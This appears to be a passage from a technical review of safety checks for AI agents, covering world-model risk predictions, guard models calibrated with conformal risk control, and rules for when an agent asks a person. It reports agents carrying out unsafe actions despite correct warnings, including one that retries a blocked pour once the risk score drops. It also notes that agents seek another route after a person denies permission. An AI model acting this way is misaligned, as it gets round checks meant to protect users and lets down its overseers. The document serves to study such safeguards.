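Optional predictions changed the office safety scores by only −3.4 to +2.6 points. Agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of office tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

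Bad predictions could explain some of this. Zhao and colleagues found that world models often missed risks, especially those several actions ahead. To remove prediction errors for the next step, they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. Replacing ordinary predictions with actual results raised the office safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini, but barely changed it for Qwen (85.1 to 84.7) and GLM (74.5 to 73.8). All three still committed violations. Because each test run covered only one action, some of these violations may have come from later steps rather than from ignored warnings.

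A correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action. In one household case, an agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output still mentioned the live strip, but the risk rating was now 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. This could have happened even if a list of the action's side effects had perfect recall.

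Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. They conclude that safety gains don't require the agent to use a prediction's content. However, they kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the check could still block dangerous actions. The result casts more doubt on the value of the explanations than on that of the check.

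*SEAM* (2026) tested agents on websites where a fact about a person made the final confirmation harmful. Harmful confirmations fell by only 5.3 percentage points when the agent was asked beforehand whether anything should stop it, or by 11.5 if the model reasoned first. Agents answered that they should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the relevant fact was on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier.

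### Calibrating the action

Both people and agents can ignore a good list, so an operator might prefer to calibrate the decision itself. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) argues for this approach in autonomous systems generally, on the grounds that their decisions ultimately matter, rather than their predictions.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian rates the risk of each proposed step from 0 to 1. If the rating is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the step. Otherwise, another model decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

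The loss is 1 if a step is harmful and the agent carries it out automatically, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the highest threshold that keeps the expected loss within a chosen limit, again assuming exchangeable cases. To set that limit at the 0.5% that an ideal reviewer achieved in the earlier example, the operator would need at least 199 calibration cases, with no harmful step carried out automatically. Each case needs only a yes-or-no label for harm instead of a full reference list.

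The limit is on harmful steps carried out, as a share of all proposed steps, including those the system stops. If the agent carries out only half of its proposed steps, a 1% limit allows 2% of those carried out to be harmful. The limit also applies to each step rather than to the whole task, so a 1% limit allows a harmful step in up to 20% of twenty-step tasks. It has an effect only if it is lower than the share of proposed steps that are harmful. If 5% of a robot's proposed steps are harmful, the robot could carry out every step and still meet a 6% limit.

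In one test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, the agent carried out 90% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful ones that it carried out. In another test at the same threshold, it carried out 93.3% of the steps, and the harmful ones it carried out made up 5.67% of all steps, which is above the limit. The second test may have included steps that went ahead after the other model reviewed them. The calibration rule doesn't cover those steps or harmful steps that the user approves.

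Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful phone tasks, separate from the calibration data. Harmful steps that went ahead made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA and 3.58% with the same agent unguarded. But CORA carried out 80% of steps, compared with 44% for the unguarded agent. Feng and colleagues call this percentage "goal achievement", although it doesn't measure whether the agent reached its goals.

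The labels also limit what the guarantee covers. Annotators judged each step from the current screen, without seeing what happened later. A step that looks harmless but causes damage the next day would count as safe, and delayed damage is one of the main reasons for listing side effects.

### Calibrating when to ask

An operator can also calibrate when the robot asks a person for help. In KnowNo, the robot asks when its prediction set contains several options. For side effects, it could ask about any action with a risk score above a threshold, which the operator could set so that the robot asks about at least 90% of harmful actions.

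Suppose the robot plans 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and asks the owner about 100, including 45 of the harmful ones. If the owner stops 80% of those 45, the other 9 go ahead, along with the 5 harmful actions the robot didn't ask about. That total of 14 is the same 1.4% as before, but the owner has reviewed 100 actions instead of 1,000. If the lighter workload lets the owner catch 95% of the 45, the figure falls to about 0.7%.

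This assumes the owner can recognise the harm. If they rely on a list with 90% recall, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 65% of harmful actions are stopped, and 1.8% of all actions still cause harm.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) describes this kind of screening as the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, but found no product that used it. The classifier that Anthropic made the default in August is similar because it blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user.

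A refusal may not stop the agent, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a person denies permission. The new route can have its own side effects, so it needs a new check.

### What each choice offers

| What the operator calibrates | Label for each past case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the list | All side effects | The reviewer overlooks a listed effect |
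| Risk of automatic actions | Harmful or not | A person approves a harmful action |
| Rule for asking | Whether the robot should have asked | The person gives the wrong answer |

A list's main advantage is that people can inspect it and use it for several decisions. An owner who reads "wet cable" can move the cable and let the robot mop, whereas an owner who sees only a risk score of 0.9 knows that something is wrong but not what it is. Two owners can also use the same list differently, since one may not mind a wet rug while the other has an antique carpet. If an owner's priorities change, the list's guarantee still holds, but a calibrated decision needs new labels and a new threshold because the definition of harm has changed.

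A calibrated decision suits harms that everyone agrees on and that happen too quickly or too often for a person to review. It limits the harm directly, so the operator doesn't have to guess how many listed effects will lead to a cancellation. The rule for when to ask a reviewer is most useful when the reviewer has little time but has information the robot lacks.

An operator could also calibrate the whole process by having real reviewers read the lists and counting a loss whenever a harmful action goes ahead. But conformal risk control requires that a longer list never increase the loss, and a reviewer tired by a longer list can miss a harmful side effect they would have caught in a shorter one. *Learn then Test* doesn't have this requirement. It tests each setting separately, so the operator could try several list lengths and keep those that pass the test.

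The tests would require reviewing many cases. As with a rare class of effects, showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure. A setting with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time, so the operator would probably need many more cases and a test that allows a few failures.
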